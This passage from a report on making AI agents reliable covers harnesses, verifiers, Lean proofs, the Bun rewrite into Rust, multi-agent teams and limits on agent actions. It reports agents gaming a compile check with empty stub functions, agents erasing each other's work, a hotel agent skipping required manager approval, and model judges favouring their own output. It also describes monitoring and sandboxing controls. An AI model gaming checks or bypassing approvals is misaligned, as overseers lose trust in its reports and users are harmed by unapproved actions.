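| Multilingual office tasks | Claude Opus 4.7: 61.2–79.7% | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.8–92.3% |

On software repairs, the gap between harnesses was smaller for the stronger models, and their having less room to improve only partly explains this. Moving from the worst harness to the best more than doubled Sonnet's odds of success but raised the Opus models' odds by only about a quarter. The other two rows show the opposite pattern. The command-line result calls for some caution because the search tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks used to score it.

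*LongHarness Bench* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It compared harnesses with simply giving the model a long problem and asking for the answer. The best harness raised GLM-5.3's score from 9.5% to 42.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 60% to 68%. A different harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 40.5%. The stronger model therefore improved less with a good harness but still did much worse with a bad one.

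In some tests, a more elaborate harness gave no benefit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness, to three others. No move raised a model's success rate, and one lowered it by 29.3 points. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a full-featured harness's advantage over a simple one fell from about 6 points to 2.67 between two generations of Qwen models, although DeepSeek models showed a different pattern. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found no steady trend among six models. A strict harness hurt a leading chat model and gave a leading reasoning model the largest benefit, but these results are tentative because the test used only 24 tasks.

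Training probably explains part of this. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research in which models trained on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A model's ability to use a particular harness then comes partly from its training, so experiments that hold the model fixed can't fully separate the effects of engineering from those of capability.

### Accepting only results that pass a check

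A verifier can improve reliability much more than a change of harness can. Suppose each run at a task succeeds with probability p, the runs are independent, and the verifier accepts every right result and rejects every wrong one. The harness can then rerun the task until a result passes. This takes 1/p runs on average, and the chance of an accepted result within k runs is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k.

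The agent succeeds only some of the time, but every result that passes the check is right. The company needs extra runs to achieve this.

| Success rate per run | Average runs needed | Runs needed for a 99% chance of an accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 459 |

Qwen3.8-27B, the hotel agent's model, solved 89.4% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% in all 20. If a company had a check that could always tell whether an attempt had succeeded, it could let the agent try each task up to 20 times, get 89.4% of them done, and give the rest to its staff. But every failed attempt has to be harmless, so the agent would need to make its attempts on a copy of the booking system.

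### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest checks. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate results. If an agent makes a mistake in proving one of them, Lean rejects the proof and the agent tries again.

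Other parts of the harness mattered besides the check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving the agents to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to prove.

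Two months later, Anthropic repeated the proof without that platform or a researcher directing the work. This time 1,000 agents, all using an early Claude Fable 5.2, coordinated through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first proof. The result is some evidence that better models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary, but the two proofs aren't directly comparable because the second team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. Anthropic also kept the Lean check and the safety controls, which suggests that coordination aids may become unnecessary sooner than verifiers.

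A sound check can also catch errors that people have missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe one published argument that they had to replace in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. An agent that trusted the literature would have repeated the mistake, and a majority vote among such agents would have confirmed it.

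Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting all three to zero is a counterexample.

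Mismatches also occur in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the check could easily assume so. The check still greatly reduces how much people need to read. Axiom's proof has 43.1 million lines of code, while the definitions that fix the meaning of its main statement take up about 5,600.

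### Software rewritten against existing tests

Few programs come with a formal proof, but many come with tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. About 64 agents worked at a time, and they translated the original 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release Claude model.

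Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. They made more than a million separate checks on a Linux machine. The agents repeatedly ran the tests and fixed whatever failed. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

At least two other agents also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program would release the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner didn't run the project without reviewers, so nobody can tell how many such errors the tests alone would have caught.

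The agents sometimes passed a check without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the new code, he made sure that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

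The new version passed every test but had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In the new language, the build for users left out the whole line, so the program never added the file. The fault didn't appear in the build that developers use for debugging.

Nineteen regressions are few for a program of this size, and the rewrite also fixed 128 older bugs. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. But Bun had an unusually thorough set of tests, built up over years, and most companies would have to write such tests first.

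### When the check is weak

Weak tests do the most damage when the agent usually fails. Suppose a check accepts every right result but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the check accepts 5% of wrong results (f = 5%), then 0.6% of accepted results are wrong when the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and 31% are wrong when it succeeds 10% of the time. A result that passes the same imperfect check is therefore more likely to be right if it comes from a better model, so the second and third views support each other. On a task that the agent can't do at all, every accepted result is wrong, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass. This makes it dangerous to retry until something passes when a task is beyond the agent's ability.

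Much work has no test. For example, nobody can write a program that decides whether a market report found the important trends. A second model can judge the report, but it may share the first model's mistakes. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Model reviewers are more useful when they point to a specific fault that somebody can confirm, as Bun's reviewers did.

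### Dividing the work among several agents

Bun's reviewers are one way of using several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving each arrangement the same computing budget. In one, a single agent did everything. In another, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, the agents debated with each other, reported to a coordinator that checked their work, or did both.

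| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, no checking | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 |

The paper's best-known finding is that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They don't mean that the teams failed 17 or four times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed more than half the time. As the last column shows, teams with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent, and separate agents failed about 18% more often.

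A simple model shows why checking matters. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong 5% of the time, and one error spoils the result. Without checks, the job fails 40% of the time. If a coordinator catches 80% of the errors, the failure rate drops to about 10%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves more generally that n unchecked agents fail at most n times as often as one. Like most such results, this assumes that the agents make errors independently.

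Agents that read each other's work can also pass on errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many others adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread from one to the next. An agent that received the error from several others was more likely to adopt it, even though they had all got it from the same source.

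Teams of agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On financial analysis, using a team with a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when the agents in a team worked separately. A single agent completed one of these tasks in three steps. A team given the same task assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

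Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower success once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust result, though their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success in results not used to fit it. The finding suggests that better models will make teams less useful on any given task. The larger teams that produced the proofs don't contradict this, because no single agent could have finished those jobs in the time and Lean checked every part.

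### Making the output repeatable

Some variation between runs comes from the computers that serve the model. The same prompt often gives different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

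When two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then change too. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of the additions usually varies because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had thought the order varied because parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times.

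The team rewrote the relevant calculations so that operations run in the same order for every batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it, and that the new version used about 34% more computation.

Repeatable output makes failures much easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce them. But it doesn't make the agent right more often. The hotel agent skipped the manager's approval in three quarters of its runs. Making its output repeatable would most likely have made it skip the approval every time it got this request. Another traveler with the same problem would word it differently, and the agent might then get the approval or skip it.

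Repeatability can therefore inflate reliability scores. If researchers run identical tasks in an identical environment, a fully repeatable agent gets a perfect consistency score, and its pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) rises to equal its pass@1. Its customers would notice no difference, and only tests that vary the wording of the tasks would show whether the agent had become more dependable.

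### Limiting what the agent can do

A harness can also reduce the harm from an agent's failures without making them less frequent. A rule that blocked the hotel agent's room changes until a manager approved them would have stopped all 15 bad runs before the agent moved any money. The traveler would still not have the right room unless the agent then asked a manager.

In *From Evidence to Action*, changing the harness around a GLM model changed how the agent failed on one set of tasks but barely changed how often it failed. The share of runs that failed because the agent acted too early fell from 66% to 29%, while the share that failed because it didn't act at all rose from 1% to 37%. For an agent that issues refunds, the new harness is far better, since a customer who gets no refund can ask again.

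Limits work best when the agent can't override them. Minutes after Sumner started the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or erased each other's work. He changed their instructions to ban those commands. Later, when some tests threatened to overload the machine, he wanted something stronger than an instruction, so he used the operating system to cap memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times when it ran out of disk space. Anthropic gave each of its 1,000 agents a separate sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

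Rollback also protects against mistakes. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, and a company could hold refunds for an hour before sending the money. The delay gives people or slower checks time to find a mistake, but customers have to wait.

Asking a person to confirm an agent's actions takes time, even when the agent is right. Suppose a wrong refund costs $90, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and each review costs $1. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, a review prevents $3.60 in losses on average. Once the error rate falls below about 1.4%, reviews cost more than they save. If a mistake costs $9,000, reviews remain worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.014%. Better models should therefore remove the need to review actions where mistakes are cheap long before those where mistakes are expensive. It makes sense to ask for confirmation only before steps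 that are costly or impossible to undo, particularly since people who approve hundreds of correct actions tend to stop reading them.

### What companies do in practice

Companies that use agents have mostly limited how much the agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 detailed case studies with a survey that drew 306 responses between July and October 2025, including 86 about systems in use or in a pilot. About two thirds of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and about three quarters of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The researchers recruited respondents largely through events and courses about agents, so the sample may not represent companies in general.

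These practices make agents safer but remove much of their appeal. An agent that stops every ten steps can't work through the night, and a fixed workflow can't handle a request its designers didn't expect. The survey is a year old, so companies may now allow longer runs. Bun's agents worked for 11 days, but they had to pass more than a million automatic checks, and Sumner spent most of that time reading their output and correcting the process.
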